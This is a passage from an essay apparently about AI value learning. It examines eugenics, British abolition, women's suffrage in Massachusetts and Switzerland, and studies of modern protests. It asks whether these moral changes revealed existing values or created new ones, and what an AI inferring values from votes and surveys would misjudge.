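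Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. Wilson (2017), in *Eugenics and Philosophy*, describes it as a mixture of science and social movement that aimed to improve human beings across generations and to turn its findings into policy. Many supporters saw themselves as progressive reformers. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in the United States in 1907, and in 1927 the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law by eight votes to one. Virginia then sterilised Carrie Buck, the woman in that case.

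Kanwal and Tran require that people endorse a change at the end of a period, so the result depends on when the period ends. An AI that checked Indiana's decision on eugenics twenty years later would have found that the country's highest court agreed with it. If it checked today, it would find almost universal condemnation. ProgressGym's score similarly relies on the judgement of later centuries. Eugenics also exposes a worse problem, because its supporters were trying to decide who would be born. If a test counts the opinions of later generations, a movement could do better on it by preventing its critics from existing.

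**Inclusion of those affected.** This test does better, and an AI could have applied it at the time. Officials decided whom to sterilise, and the people they chose had little say. Buck formally took part through a lawyer, but he had served on the board of the institution that wanted to sterilise her, and he called no witnesses in her defence. An AI would have had to look beyond the formal procedure to see that nobody had represented her interests. It would also have had to reject the eugenicists' claim that people like Buck were unfit to judge their own interests.

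Applied strictly, the test rules out too much. No enslaved person sat in the British Parliament that abolished slavery, and the legislatures that first gave women the vote were all male. A narrower version might be that nobody should lose rights through a process that shut them out. The sterilisation laws would fail this test and both reforms would pass, since slaveholders and men had plenty of influence. But it would also allow a majority to hear a minority out, outvote it and take away its rights.

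**Survival of open criticism.** Eugenics had public critics throughout. G. K. Chesterton published *Eugenics and Other Evils* in 1922, and Pope Pius XI condemned compulsory sterilisation in 1930. The House of Commons rejected a proposal for voluntary sterilisation in 1931, while American states went on sterilising people without their consent for decades. So in the early 1930s, eugenic sterilisation was failing this test in Britain but passing it in Virginia. Nazi crimes later did much to discredit it, so it is hard to say how long it would have survived against argument alone. Most of the sterilisations would already have taken place by the time an AI that waited for the critics to win reached its judgement.

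The tests would still have given an AI reasons for caution, especially because the people harmed had so little say. Buchanan's (2007) *Institutions, Beliefs and Ethics*, an analysis of what went wrong in coercive eugenics, suggests what the tests leave out. Stephen Kershnar, a critic of the argument, summarises it as claiming that the case for coercion rested on bad empirical work and a misunderstanding of rights. Better science could have corrected the empirical work. But whether a state may sterilise someone whose condition really is hereditary is a question about rights, and an AI would need some view of rights to answer it.

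## What changed in the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage

Enslaved people in Britain's colonies opposed slavery before there was a campaign against it, and had run away and rebelled for as long as the colonies had existed. Mary Prince, who was born into slavery in Bermuda, insisted in her 1831 account of her life that all slaves wanted to be free. If British abolition created a new value, it must have done so among free people, including the lawmakers with the power to end slavery. So whether θ had to change depends partly on whose wishes it represented. An AI serving everyone under British rule in 1787 would have found strong opposition to slavery, while one serving only free Britons might have found much less.

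The campaign for women's suffrage is harder to describe in this way, because many women opposed it. But it left better evidence, since Swiss men voted on it by secret ballot twice, twelve years apart. In both campaigns, some people learned new facts, some spoke up, some found out what they already cared about, some came to care about something new, and some gained a say that others had denied them.

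### Petitions and sugar

In May 1787, twelve men founded a society in London to end the slave trade. Nine of them were Quakers, according to *Networks*, a history of the early abolition societies. The society did not ask for an end to slavery itself, and in 1788 it published a statement denying that this had ever been part of its plan. Ottobah Cugoano, a formerly enslaved man living in London, had demanded an end to slavery in a book the year before.

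In December 1787, abolitionists in Manchester drew up a petition against the slave trade and paid newspapers across Britain to print an appeal for more petitions. 10,639 people, more than a fifth of the town, signed the Manchester petition, according to Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament*. Parliament received over a hundred such petitions in 1788 and 519 in 1792, the latter by the National Library of Scotland's count. Oldfield (1998) puts the number of people who signed in 1792 at 400,000 in *Popular Politics and British Anti-Slavery*.

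Opposition to the trade did not necessarily grow fivefold in those four years, because the campaign also reached more people. The London society's first list of provincial contacts had only one name in Scotland, and Scotland sent few petitions in 1788. Early in 1792 the society sent an agent, William Dickson, to tour Scotland, which sent 185 petitions that year. Some Scots may have changed their minds since 1788, but many were probably being asked to petition for the first time.

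The number of signatures also depended on what the petition asked for. Huzzey's *A Microhistory of British Anti-Slavery Petitioning* studies the organisers in Plymouth, where a meeting in 1823 agreed to petition for gradual abolition. But the organisers' most prominent demand in the 1820s was milder treatment of slaves, probably because this would attract the most support. One of them wrote in his diary that a meeting in 1826 was about gradually abolishing slavery, although the official request for it mentioned only slavery's "mitigation". An AI that read the request would have underestimated what at least one organiser wanted. Historians cannot check who signed most of the petitions to Parliament, because clerks threw the originals away or the 1834 fire at the Palace of Westminster destroyed them.

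After 1792, war with France and fear of revolution made mass petitioning look dangerous, and it largely stopped. Discovering Bristol notes that popular support could harm the cause by frightening the government. Parliament still abolished the British slave trade in 1807. An AI that treated petitions as a direct measure of opposition to the trade would have concluded that the public had lost interest, when people may only have been keeping quiet.

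Organisers tried to inform people before asking for their support. Defenders of the slave trade claimed that it trained men for the navy, so Thomas Clarkson, the society's main investigator, collected the crew lists of slave ships to show how many British sailors died on them. The Plymouth committee drew a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* that showed how tightly its owners packed people below deck. In 1789, Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, published an account of his life and toured the country to sell it. For the 1792 campaign, organisers instructed supporters to hand out a summary of the evidence without mentioning petitions, and to keep "informing the minds of the people" until it was time to sign. Someone who had always hated cruelty could read the summary and sign without any change in θ.

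Few people in Manchester needed courage to sign a petition against the slave trade, but Liverpool depended on the trade. According to *The Breakthrough 1787–92*, carpenters in Liverpool discussed pulling down abolitionists' houses if Parliament ended the trade. Silence in Liverpool was therefore weaker evidence of support for the trade than silence elsewhere.

The sugar boycott is better evidence than the petitions of how much people cared, because giving up sugar was a daily sacrifice and signing a petition was not. In 1791, William Fox published a pamphlet arguing that anyone who ate a pound of West Indian sugar consumed two ounces of human flesh. By the end of the year, one printer had produced 70,000 copies, and Clarkson believed that 25,000 families had stopped using the sugar. Women and poor men could take part although they had no vote. These families now acted as though the suffering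 of people they had never met mattered to them. Perhaps they would always have cared if they had thought about it, or perhaps the campaign made them care. The boycott fits both explanations, and there are no earlier interviews with the families that might help decide between them.

### Revolts and compensation

In August 1791, enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue began the revolt that led to Haiti's independence in 1804. In Jamaica, tens of thousands of enslaved people rose up in the last days of 1831. Colonial troops and courts killed more than 500 of them. Less than two years later, the British Parliament passed an act to end slavery in most of the empire.

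The revolts changed what free people expected to happen, though they probably did not change what enslaved people wanted. At first this worked against abolition, because planters blamed abolitionists for the violence in Saint-Domingue. By 1833, the danger seemed to come from keeping slavery. One member of Parliament might have voted to end it because he feared another revolt, while caring no more about enslaved people than before. Another might have voted the same way out of sympathy after reading Mary Prince. An AI that saw only their votes could not tell which motive each had.

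Parliament accepted enslaved people's claim to be free only after satisfying their owners' claim to have lost property. It paid the owners £20 million, which was about 40% of the government's annual spending and came to £25 for each of the about 800,000 people enslaved. The enslaved people received none of it. Parliament also made most of them work for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838, without pay for most of the week.

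The payment to slave owners is reasonable evidence that the free public valued abolition, since it cost nearly £1 for every person in the United Kingdom. It is little evidence of what the owners valued, because an owner who would have refused to free anyone for nothing could accept £25 for each enslaved person without thinking differently about slavery.

### Why Parliament acted

If Parliament abolished slavery only because it was no longer profitable, there may have been no change of values to explain. The historian Eric Williams made the best-known argument of this kind in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He held that the West Indian plantations declined after the American Revolution, and that Britain's new industrialists had little reason to protect expensive colonial sugar.

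Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave colonies were still growing in value when Parliament ended the trade in 1807. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape later estimated that the effort against the slave trade cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income a year for sixty years. These are strong objections to Williams's account of 1807, but his argument works better for 1833, when sugar planters were in financial trouble and compensation would have looked attractive to many of them.

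Drescher thinks the decisive factor was pressure on Parliament from large numbers of ordinary people. Manchester's opposition to the slave trade supports his view, because the city's cotton industry relied on slavery and London journalists had expected northern England to defend the trade. But pressure cannot be the whole explanation, since the trade ended in 1807 without anything like the petitions of 1792. Economic change may have helped produce the pressure. Huzzey finds that the Plymouth organisers were often lawyers, doctors and clergymen who also ran the town's library and professional societies. A growing commercial town had more such people, and they already had experience organising meetings.

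The historian Christopher Brown, who stressed how unusual the British campaign was, thinks it depended on the American Revolution. *Networks* gives two reasons this is plausible. American independence halved the number of slaves in the British Empire, which made ending slavery there a smaller task. It also weakened the political opposition. Clarkson admitted in 1788 that no minister would have listened to the abolitionists while America was British. The philosopher William MacAskill goes further and argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that the world could have industrialised and kept slavery.

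If they are right, an AI could not have predicted abolition in 1770 by extending existing trends. But their argument does not show that Britons' values were also accidental. It may have taken luck for anyone to organise a campaign, even if most people would have supported one whenever it came. In 1788, Britons sent a hundred petitions in a few months, which suggests that many would have. A public that first had to be argued out of defending the trade would not have responded so quickly. This supports the view that protest reveals existing values.

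Emancipation took much longer. The London society disowned it in 1788, but by about 1831 its successors were demanding immediate emancipation. The campaigners might have been hiding a more radical aim for some of that time, but many of the people who demanded emancipation in 1831 had not been born in 1788. Their commitment to ending slavery, and to paying for emancipation, is better evidence that the campaign helped to form a new public value. But without surveys, nobody can tell how much of that commitment came from the campaign rather than from religion, economic change or the revolts.

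### Women who opposed votes for women

Opponents of women's suffrage could point to organisations of women who agreed with them, while defenders of slavery had no comparable organisations of enslaved people to cite. In Massachusetts, women had been able to vote for school committees since 1879. In 1895, the state legislature held an advisory vote on whether they should also vote in town and city elections. Women could take part in the advisory vote because, according to the rule quoted by the Acton Historical Society, it was open to everyone qualified to vote for a school committee.

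Women responded by founding an association to oppose any extension of the vote. Its members argued that "the great majority" of women did not want the vote, according to the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Massachusetts Debates a Woman’s Right to Vote*. They held conventions, wore red roses and distributed cartoons. The National Park Service's *Anti-Suffrage in Massachusetts* describes a newspaper, *The Remonstrance*, that reported on the supposed failures of states where women already voted.

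Ballotpedia's *1895 ballot measures* records 109,174 votes in favour and 187,837 against. Officials counted men's and women's ballots separately, and the two results were very different:

| Voters | Yes | No | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 86,970 | 186,976 | 32% |
| Women | 22,204 | 861 | 96% |
| All | 109,174 | 187,837 | 37% |

Suffragists could say that women had voted yes by 25 to one, but only about 4% of the women who could have registered took part. Opponents of suffrage treated the rest as a silent majority, and a leaflet from the time, the Lewis Suffrage Collection's *No woman suffrage vote*, argued that women would not get the vote until most of them wanted it.

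Neither side could prove its case from these figures. Some opponents had advised women not to vote, so staying home could mean firm opposition. It could also mean that a woman did not care, had not registered, feared her husband's disapproval or, as both campaigns suspected, thought the exercise was a political stunt. Depending on what the absent women wanted, support among all women could have been anywhere from 4% to over 99%. An AI would have had to assume why they stayed away, and its assumptions would have determined nearly the whole result.

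The women who organised against the vote are harder to explain. They published, lobbied and spoke in public to keep women out of politics, and judging by what they did, they meant it. One could say that they had adapted their preferences to a society run by men, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest can happen, but their campaigning does not look like resignation. If the later success of suffrage revealed values that these women already held, they would have discovered those values only after much more experience or reflection.

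### Why politicians gave women the vote

Legislators sometimes acted before voters changed their minds. Massachusetts men rejected full suffrage in 1915 by almost two to one, nearly the same margin as in 1895. Four years later, their legislature ratified the Nineteenth Amendment, which gave women the vote nationally. Mass Moments, a history of the state, credits the First World War with the turnaround. Suffragists offered to support the war in exchange for the vote, and President Wilson then called suffrage a necessary war measure.

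Dawn Teele, a political scientist, argues in *Forging the Franchise* (2018) that politicians gave women the vote when they faced strong competition and expected to win women's support. In France, for example, many anticlerical left-wing politicians resisted women's suffrage because they feared that women would vote as their priests advised. If Teele is right, a legislature could change its position because its members' electoral incentives changed, even if their values stayed the same.

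Swiss politicians had more complicated motives. In 1958, both chambers of parliament approved women's suffrage by more than two to one and sent it to a popular vote. Rielle (2010), in *«Der Staat, das ist der Mann»*, explains that many opponents voted for the proposal or abstained because they wanted male voters to reject it, and some hoped a rejection would keep the issue off the agenda for a long time. The government had its own reason to act because it wanted compulsory civil defence service for women, and women's groups had threatened to campaign against that under the slogan "no duties without rights". An AI that inferred the politicians' values from the 1958 vote would have greatly overestimated their support for equality.

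### Switzerland votes twice

Popular votes are better evidence about ordinary men. Ballotpedia's *State women's suffrage ballot measures* shows that nine of the 15 American states that approved women's suffrage had rejected it the first time. But settlers were moving into many of these states, so different men may have voted each time. Switzerland had a more stable population, and its all-male electorate voted by secret ballot on essentially the same question on 1 February 1959 and 7 February 1971.

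The 1971 figures below come from the official count that the Swiss government sent to parliament (Bundesrat, 1971). The detailed 1959 figures come from *1959 Swiss referendums*, and the percentages there match those in *Die Frauen und das Schweizer Parlament* (Parlamentsdienste, 2025), a history by the parliament's staff.

| | 1959 | 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| Men entitled to vote | 1,480,555 | 1,654,708 |
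| Turnout | 66.7% | 57.7% |
| Yes | 323,727 (33.1%) | 621,109 (65.7%) |
| No | 654,939 (66.9%) | 323,882 (34.3%) |

Support rose by 32.6 percentage points in twelve years. Some of the rise must have come from young men replacing old ones. Switzerland had around 80,000 births a year in the 1940s, about half of them boys. Allowing for early deaths and foreigners, roughly 450,000 men must have reached the voting age of 20 between the two votes. They would have made up about 27% of the electorate in 1971. Since the electorate grew by about 174,000, about 276,000 of the men on the 1959 rolls, or 19%, must have died or left.

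Suppose for now that every group had the same turnout. If the men who left had been 20% in favour, those who remained had been about 36% in favour in 1959. If none of them changed his mind and 80% of the new voters said yes, the result in 1971 would have been

0.73 × 36% + 0.27 × 80% = 48%.

On these assumptions, new voters and departures explain about 15 points of the rise, a little under half. Even if every man who left had voted no and every new voter had voted yes, the result would have been only 57%, almost nine points below the actual one. So unless turnout changed a great deal, many men must have voted differently in 1971 from how they would have voted in 1959.

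This isn't certain, because turnout fell. If opponents died or left at the same rate as everyone else, about 530,000 of the men who voted no in 1959 could still vote in 1971. There were only 323,882 no votes that year, so at least 200,000 of these men had changed sides or stayed at home. Many might have stayed at home because their campaign looked hopeless. Every national party supported suffrage in 1971, and opponents complained that nobody would listen to them any more, as Rielle describes in a companion article, *Das Ende der Männerdemokratie* (2010).

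The closer together two votes are, the less of the change between them new voters can explain. Parlamentsdienste report that support for women's suffrage among men in the canton of Ticino rose from 48% in 1966 to 63% in 1969. About 7% of the electorate would have been new, enough to account for at most four of the 15 points. In St. Gallen, 46% of men supported women's suffrage at the national level in February 1971, and 65% supported it at the cantonal level in 1972. One year's new voters could have added little more than one point. Differences in turnout or in the question might explain part of these increases, but the most natural explanation for much of them is that men changed their minds.

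### What the Swiss men had changed their minds about

The national ballots were secret, so the swing is unlikely to reflect an end to preference falsification. A man who privately supported women's suffrage in 1959 could vote for it without his neighbours finding out. Glarus, by contrast, decides cantonal questions at an open-air assembly, where citizens vote by raising their hands. In February 1971, only 41% of its men supported national suffrage in the secret ballot, yet the assembly accepted cantonal suffrage later that year. Social pressure might have affected the public vote, but the national question was settled by then, and some opponents may have accepted the result.

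Men may also have learned that their fears were mistaken. In 1959, opponents warned that women's suffrage would damage family life, help the Bolsheviks and endanger the open-air assemblies. Within about a year, Vaud, Neuchâtel and Geneva let women vote in cantonal elections, and none of these harms followed. Supporters stressed this in 1971. A man who had voted no only because he feared an upheaval could then vote yes with the same θ.

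Support rose about as much in Bern, which had not yet given women the vote in cantonal elections, as it did in those three cantons. It rose from 35% to 67% in Bern, compared with 60% to 91% in Geneva, 51% to 84% in Vaud and 52% to 82% in Neuchâtel. If local experience was the main cause, support should have risen most in the three cantons. However, support there had less room to rise, and men in Bern could read about those cantons' experience in the newspapers. Still, the comparison suggests that men did not need to see women voting in their own canton to change their minds.

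A vote on one law may also be a poor measure of voters' values. According to Parlamentsdienste, 79% of the men who voted in Obwalden in 1969 approved women's suffrage in the canton, but 53% rejected it at the national level in 1971. Obwalden's men are unlikely to have turned against women's suffrage in two years. Different men may have voted, or some may have objected to the national government deciding the question. An AI that learned only from the 1971 vote could have mistaken an objection to federal control for opposition to women's suffrage.

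Some men probably came to value equality for its own sake. The Swiss Federal Archives' *Women's suffrage in Switzerland* credits the change to women's persistence, a more liberal society and pressure from abroad. By 1971, newspapers were calling it unjustifiable to exclude women from a right that men would not give up. But nobody recorded what most voters were thinking. The swing is good evidence against an AI's assumption that men's stated preferences are fixed, but much weaker evidence against an assumption that they always cared about fairness and had misjudged what it required.

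### Whose preferences counted

In some places, women's views were clear well before men changed theirs. In 1952, 85% of the women who voted in a poll in Geneva wanted political rights. Turnout was 59%, so at least half of all eligible women said yes, which is a far firmer result than the one in Massachusetts. The following year, only 43% of Geneva's men agreed to let women vote. In Basel-Stadt in 1954, 73% of women and 45% of men were in favour.

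The evidence from the city of Zurich was less clear. In a 1955 survey with an 84% response rate, 80% of the women wanted some kind of vote, but only about 40% accepted full political rights. Statistik Stadt Zürich's *Zürcher Frauenbefragung 1955* (1955) reports that the organisers could not check for misuse of the forms as strictly as in a real ballot. A woman who filled in the form at home may also have had less privacy than in a polling booth.

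The Swiss parliament rejected proposals to ask women across the country what they thought in 1951, 1954 and 1959. When another member proposed it in 1970, his colleagues saw it as a delaying tactic and voted it down by 130 to 1. An AI asked to serve the Swiss public would therefore have had plenty of data on men but only scattered local data on women. If it had assumed that women agreed with their husbands, it would have been badly wrong in Geneva.

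Peter von Roten, a member of parliament who wanted to introduce women's suffrage without a popular vote, complained in 1951 about leaving the decision to men. He said that the French Revolution would never have abolished feudal privileges if it had asked the people who enjoyed them. His objection would also apply to an AI that took existing voters' preferences as its goal. In 1959, such an AI would have opposed women's suffrage even if it had learned those preferences perfectly.

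Women could also gain the vote without persuading the men around them. In Appenzell Innerrhoden, only 5% of men voted for women's suffrage in 1959, and the canton kept women out of cantonal politics until the Federal Supreme Court forced it to admit them in November 1990. Sauer counts both better attitudes and better social arrangements as moral progress. The ruling improved the canton's social arrangements by making women's claims count, whether or not its men had changed their minds.

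### How much the protests contributed

On 1 March 1969, about 5,000 people marched on the parliament in Bern. The government was planning to sign the European Convention on Human Rights with an exception that would let Switzerland go on excluding women from voting. Emilie Lieberherr, who spoke for the marchers, told the crowd they had come to demand their rights, not to beg for them.

The march and the wider protests clearly affected lawmakers. Rielle reports that the upper chamber blocked the convention later that year and wanted the exceptions removed quickly, which left the government little choice but to propose a second vote. The effect on male voters is harder to find, because much of the change came earlier. In the canton of Zurich, support among men rose from 29% in 1954 to 46% in 1966 and 57% in 1970, so at least 17 of the 28 points came before the march. The women's movement campaigned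 throughout that period and may have caused some of the earlier rise, but so may television, rising prosperity or the example of other countries. The cantonal votes are too few and too far apart to separate the effects of these possible causes.

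## What studies of modern protests show about attitudes

In the canton of Zurich, men's support for women's suffrage was rising well before the 1969 march on Bern, so it is hard to tell how much the march added to that support. Researchers studying newer protests have the same difficulty, because protests tend to be largest where many people already agree with them. Some have therefore looked for cases where chance affected a protest's size or timing.

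Even a protest with a proven effect may leave θ unchanged, if it affects only what people believe about the facts, how much attention they pay to an issue, whether they vote, or what they are willing to say.

### Rain on the day of a rally

On 15 April 2009, the day American tax returns were due, the Tea Party, a new conservative movement, held rallies across the United States. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, used the weather to estimate the rallies' effects. Rain kept some people at home, and whether it rained in a county that day should have had little to do with its politics. If dry counties later became more conservative than otherwise similar rainy ones, their larger rallies were probably the reason.

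According to The Harvard Crimson (2013), researchers estimated that 440,000 to 810,000 protesters added 3.2 to 5.8 million Republican votes in the 2010 House elections, or about seven votes per protester. At that rate, if 500 people attended a rally in a rainy county and 1,000 attended one in a similar county without rain, the second county would later cast about 3,500 more Republican votes.

Good weather also increased public support for Tea Party positions, and members of Congress voted more conservatively after large protests in their districts. Madestam and colleagues conclude that protests work by influencing political views "rather than solely through the revelation of existing political preferences", so they partly agree with the creation view.

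The rain is good evidence that the rallies caused these differences, but weaker evidence of how they did so. A large rally could have persuaded undecided neighbours. It could also have shown conservatives how many people agreed with them, so that more of them spoke up and voted, as in Kuran's account of preference falsification. Vote totals reflect both changes of mind and changes in turnout, and a survey answer could reflect a new opinion or an old one newly voiced. Opinions about tax depend on beliefs about the economy as well as values. Neighbouring counties also share weather, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

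Michael Dickens's *Do protests work* (2025) reviews mainly natural experiments like this one. It finds that protests probably have effects in some circumstances, but that it is unclear how far the results generalise.

### Pedestrians in Berlin

*Beyond Persuasion* reports an experiment in Berlin in which researchers randomly routed pedestrians either past or away from three large climate strikes. Those who walked past gave substantially more money to climate causes immediately afterwards. The researchers detected no effect on their attitudes to the climate, their voting intentions or their sense of what other people approve of.

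This experiment comes closer than the others to separating values from behaviour. People's answers suggest that the march prompted them to act on concern they already had, whereas an AI that learned from the donations alone might have concluded that the march had made them care more about the climate. But walking past one march is a brief experience, and both groups had probably heard of the strikes already. If protests change values through months of news coverage, they would have changed both groups equally, and the experiment would not have detected the change.

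### After the killing of George Floyd

On 25 May 2020, a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, an unarmed Black man. A video of the killing appeared the next day, and protests spread across the country. In *The Opinion-Mobilizing Effect of Social Protest against Police Violence*, Reny and Newman (2021) studied how the protests affected attitudes. They used an online survey that questioned about 900 Americans a day from July 2019 to September 2020, for a total of 378,507 people. They compared answers from just before and just after 28 May, by which time the protests were nationwide.

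Unfavourable views of the police rose by 0.28 on a four-point scale, as if 28 people in every 100 had moved one step. Perceived discrimination against Black Americans rose by 0.19 on a five-point scale. Perceived discrimination is a factual belief, and a judgement of the police depends partly on beliefs about what they do. Neither measures how much someone values equal treatment. A woman who had always valued it, and who learned from the news that the police treated Black people worse than she had thought, would change both answers without any change in her θ.

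Reny and Newman found that almost all the change in answers was among strong Democrats and people with little racial prejudice. More prejudiced and more conservative people changed only slightly and briefly, or not at all, so the protests left the country more divided about the police. This pattern is easier to explain as sympathetic people learning something than as the public acquiring a new value. However, the survey sampled different people each week, so it cannot show whether any one person changed her mind or only became more willing to say what she thought.

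Reny and Newman's study also cannot fully separate the effect of the protests from the effect of George Floyd's killing. They found little or no change in attitudes to the police after 15 other police killings of unarmed Black people during the survey period. None of the 15 had led to nationwide protests, which suggests that protest mattered, but none had received much national news coverage either. Opinion changed about as much in counties without protests as in counties with several. It did not change significantly among people who did not follow politics or the news, so any effect of the protests seems to have come through the media.

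White Americans' answers drifted back towards their earlier level over the summer, while the changes among Black, Latino and Asian Americans looked more durable. Several months after the killing, strong Democrats and less prejudiced people still had worse views of the police than before it. The Pew Research Center found that support for the Black Lives Matter movement fell from 67% of American adults in June 2020 to 51% in 2023. Neither of Reny and Newman's questions measured support for the movement, but the fall suggests that much of what people said in June 2020 was a response to events at the time.

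### Attention without agreement

Most protests have far less effect than these. In *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, Gethin and Pons (2024) studied 14 waves of protest between 2017 and 2022, including the Women's Marches, the climate strikes, the March for Our Lives against gun violence and the Floyd protests. They tracked tweets, Google searches and surveys before and after each wave began. Because an event such as a killing can change opinion by itself, they separately analysed protests that organisers had planned months in advance.

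The table shows the average changes. The first three rows are in standard deviations, a measure of how much something normally varies. The last two are in percentage points and cover only the five movements that took place while a daily survey was running.

| Outcome | All movements | Planned in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets about the issue | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| Google searches about the issue | +1.7 | +0.7 |
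| Naming the issue as a top national problem (first month) | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| Stating any opinion on related questions | +0.7 points | Not significant |
| Giving a liberal answer | +0.8 points | Not significant |

The protests reliably drew attention, but online interest returned to normal within about two weeks. The small average change in opinions came almost entirely from the Floyd protests. Size does not explain the difference, since the first Women's March had more than four million participants but did not produce a similar change. Policy views also changed no more in counties with protests than in other counties, and the data were precise enough to rule out differences of more than one percentage point.

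In Britain, the share of people polled who named the environment among the country's three most important issues rose from 17% to 29% around Extinction Rebellion's protests in April 2019, according to the Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). The fund gives money to climate activists, so it has an interest in such results, and the poll had no comparison group that missed the protests. People may also rank the environment higher because it is in the news, without becoming more willing to give up anything for it.

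After the Floyd protests, the share of people who stated any opinion on racial issues rose by four percentage points, and so did the share of liberal answers among those with an opinion. New opinions could account for much of the second increase. Suppose 40 people in 100 give a liberal answer, 40 give a conservative one and 20 are unsure. If four of the unsure people then give a liberal answer, the liberal share of those with an opinion rises from 50% to 44/84, or about 52%. That is a little over half of the increase, without anyone abandoning a conservative view. One or two conservatives changing sides would account for the rest.

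Gethin and Pons cannot tell whether the four people who had been unsure formed an opinion for the first time or already had one and had kept it to themselves. People are less likely to hide an opinion for fear of disapproval in an online survey than in conversation with neighbours, but they can also answer "not sure" to avoid admitting something to themselves.

Their results seem to conflict with the rainfall study, which found large effects from much smaller crowds. This may be because the Tea Party rallies helped build local groups, which then had a year and a half to campaign before the election. Gethin and Pons note that many recent protests formed quickly through social media and had no stable leadership. A protest may do more to change people's minds if it leaves behind an organisation that keeps talking to them.

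### Backlash

Protests can also backfire. Gethin and Pons found that after protests planned in advance, slightly fewer people intended to vote and approval of President Trump rose. They advise caution because these effects appear in only some of the movements and not in the comparison between counties.

The evidence for a backlash in the 1960s is stronger. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) compares how peaceful and violent protests by Black Americans affected news coverage and voting. According to PoliSciData's summary, peaceful protests drew favourable coverage, especially when the police or vigilantes attacked the marchers, and nearby counties gave Democratic presidential candidates 1.6–2.5% more of the vote. Violence by protesters drew coverage about law and order. Wasow estimates that in 1968 the violence moved 1.5–7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, possibly enough to decide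 the presidential election.

These are effects on votes, and voters could have moved in both directions without any change in their values. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, most white voters had sided with civil rights and backed Lyndon Johnson in 1964. One of them might have valued both racial equality and public order from 1964 to 1968. When the news showed police beating peaceful marchers, both values would have led her to side with the marchers. When it showed burning buildings, the two values conflicted, and she might have voted for order. An AI that inferred her values from her votes would have wrongly concluded that she had turned against equality, when only the choice she faced had changed.

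The results may not apply to current protests. In the same article, the political scientist Ryan Enos points out that the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent ones and happened when racial tension was close to its peak. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals*, a review of evidence for campaigners, concludes that nonviolent tactics are more successful and less risky. But its confidence in this is only low to moderate, because most of the evidence comes from case studies, with few experiments or long-term studies.

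### Effects after forty years

If protest creates values, its effects should outlast the news coverage. Mazumder (2018), in *The Persistent Effect of U.S. Civil Rights Protests on Political Attitudes*, argues that the civil rights movement changed attitudes for decades. Using surveys from 2006 to 2011, he compared white people in counties that had civil rights protests between 1960 and 1965 with those in counties that had none. Those in the counties with protests were more likely to identify as Democrats and expressed less racial resentment, and their support for affirmative action was about two percentage points higher.

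Biggs, Barrie and Andrews (2020), in *Did local civil rights protest liberalize whites' racial attitudes?*, found two serious problems with Mazumder's study. First, Mazumder counted only protests that the *New York Times* reported, and the newspaper missed many. In the spring of 1960, Black protesters held sit-ins in 64 Southern counties, but the newspaper reported no civil rights protest in 20 of them. Second, he did not control for college education. Students led many of the protests, and graduates tend to have more liberal views on race. A county with a large university was therefore more likely to have both a protest in 1960 and liberal residents in 2010, even if the protest changed nobody's mind.

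When Biggs and colleagues controlled for education and other county characteristics, the effect on attitudes to affirmative action fell to about one point. They tested how three measures of protest related to three attitudes, and eight of the nine results were no longer statistically significant. The exception was that white people expressed less racial resentment in counties with more reported protests.

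Biggs and colleagues still think the movement had a powerful influence on white Americans, but they doubt that it was strongest near the protests. Organisers in Birmingham and Selma often wanted to provoke a violent response that would shock people hundreds of miles away and force the federal government to act. If they succeeded, white people in Ohio changed at least as much as those in Alabama, and a comparison between nearby and distant counties would show little difference. The same limitation applies to the county comparisons of the Floyd protests.

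Support for affirmative action is also an imperfect measure of values, since someone can care about racial equality and doubt that the policy promotes it. Many people in the later surveys were not yet born in 1965 or lived elsewhere at the time. So even a secure result would show only that places with protests came to have more liberal residents, not that anyone's θ had changed.

### Whether adults change or new generations replace them

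Some of the rise in Swiss men's support for women's suffrage came from young men replacing old ones. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) studied how often individual adults change. They examined 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour from an American survey that questioned the same people three times, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014.

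Kiley and Vaisey's method relies on the third interview. Someone who gives a different answer the second time may have changed their mind or answered carelessly. A real change should still show up two years later, while a careless answer has no bearing on the next one. For example, 2,259 people said in all three interviews whether a woman should be able to have a legal abortion after a rape, and 257 changed their answer between the first and second. If none of these changes had been real, about half of the 257, or 129, would have given the new answer the third time, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. Some of the 129 may also have changed their minds, but allowing for that raises the total to only about 37 people, or 1.6%.

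About 40% of the measures showed no sign of lasting change. On most of the others, less than 1% of people made a lasting change every two years, and the rate was never above 5%. All the evidence of lasting change in whether people considered themselves liberal or conservative came from people aged 30 or under.

Gay rights was the main exception. All six questions about it showed lasting change among adults, which Kiley and Vaisey attribute to the issue's prominence and to social movement activity. Opinion on legalising marijuana also changed a lot in those years, but mostly because younger people replaced older ones. The contrast suggests that a prominent campaign can get adults to change their minds, although the study did not measure protest. It also cannot distinguish people who changed their values from people who began to voice values they already held. A man who had always supported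 gay marriage, but first admitted it to an interviewer in 2008 and did so again in 2010, would look the same in the data as a man who had changed his mind.

The method also misses a kind of change that matters for moral revolutions. If everyone becomes more liberal by the same amount, it records a change in the average but counts nobody as having changed. A rate of 1% every two years would amount to only 6% over twelve years, far too little to explain the swing among Swiss men between 1959 and 1971. Either adults sometimes change much faster than Americans did between 2006 and 2014, or such swings are partly uniform shifts, which the method cannot detect.

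Later research has found somewhat more change. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* examines 609 survey questions in five countries and finds that change within individuals is common but usually small. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six longer-running surveys and argues that people can still change after their formative years, for instance after major life events.

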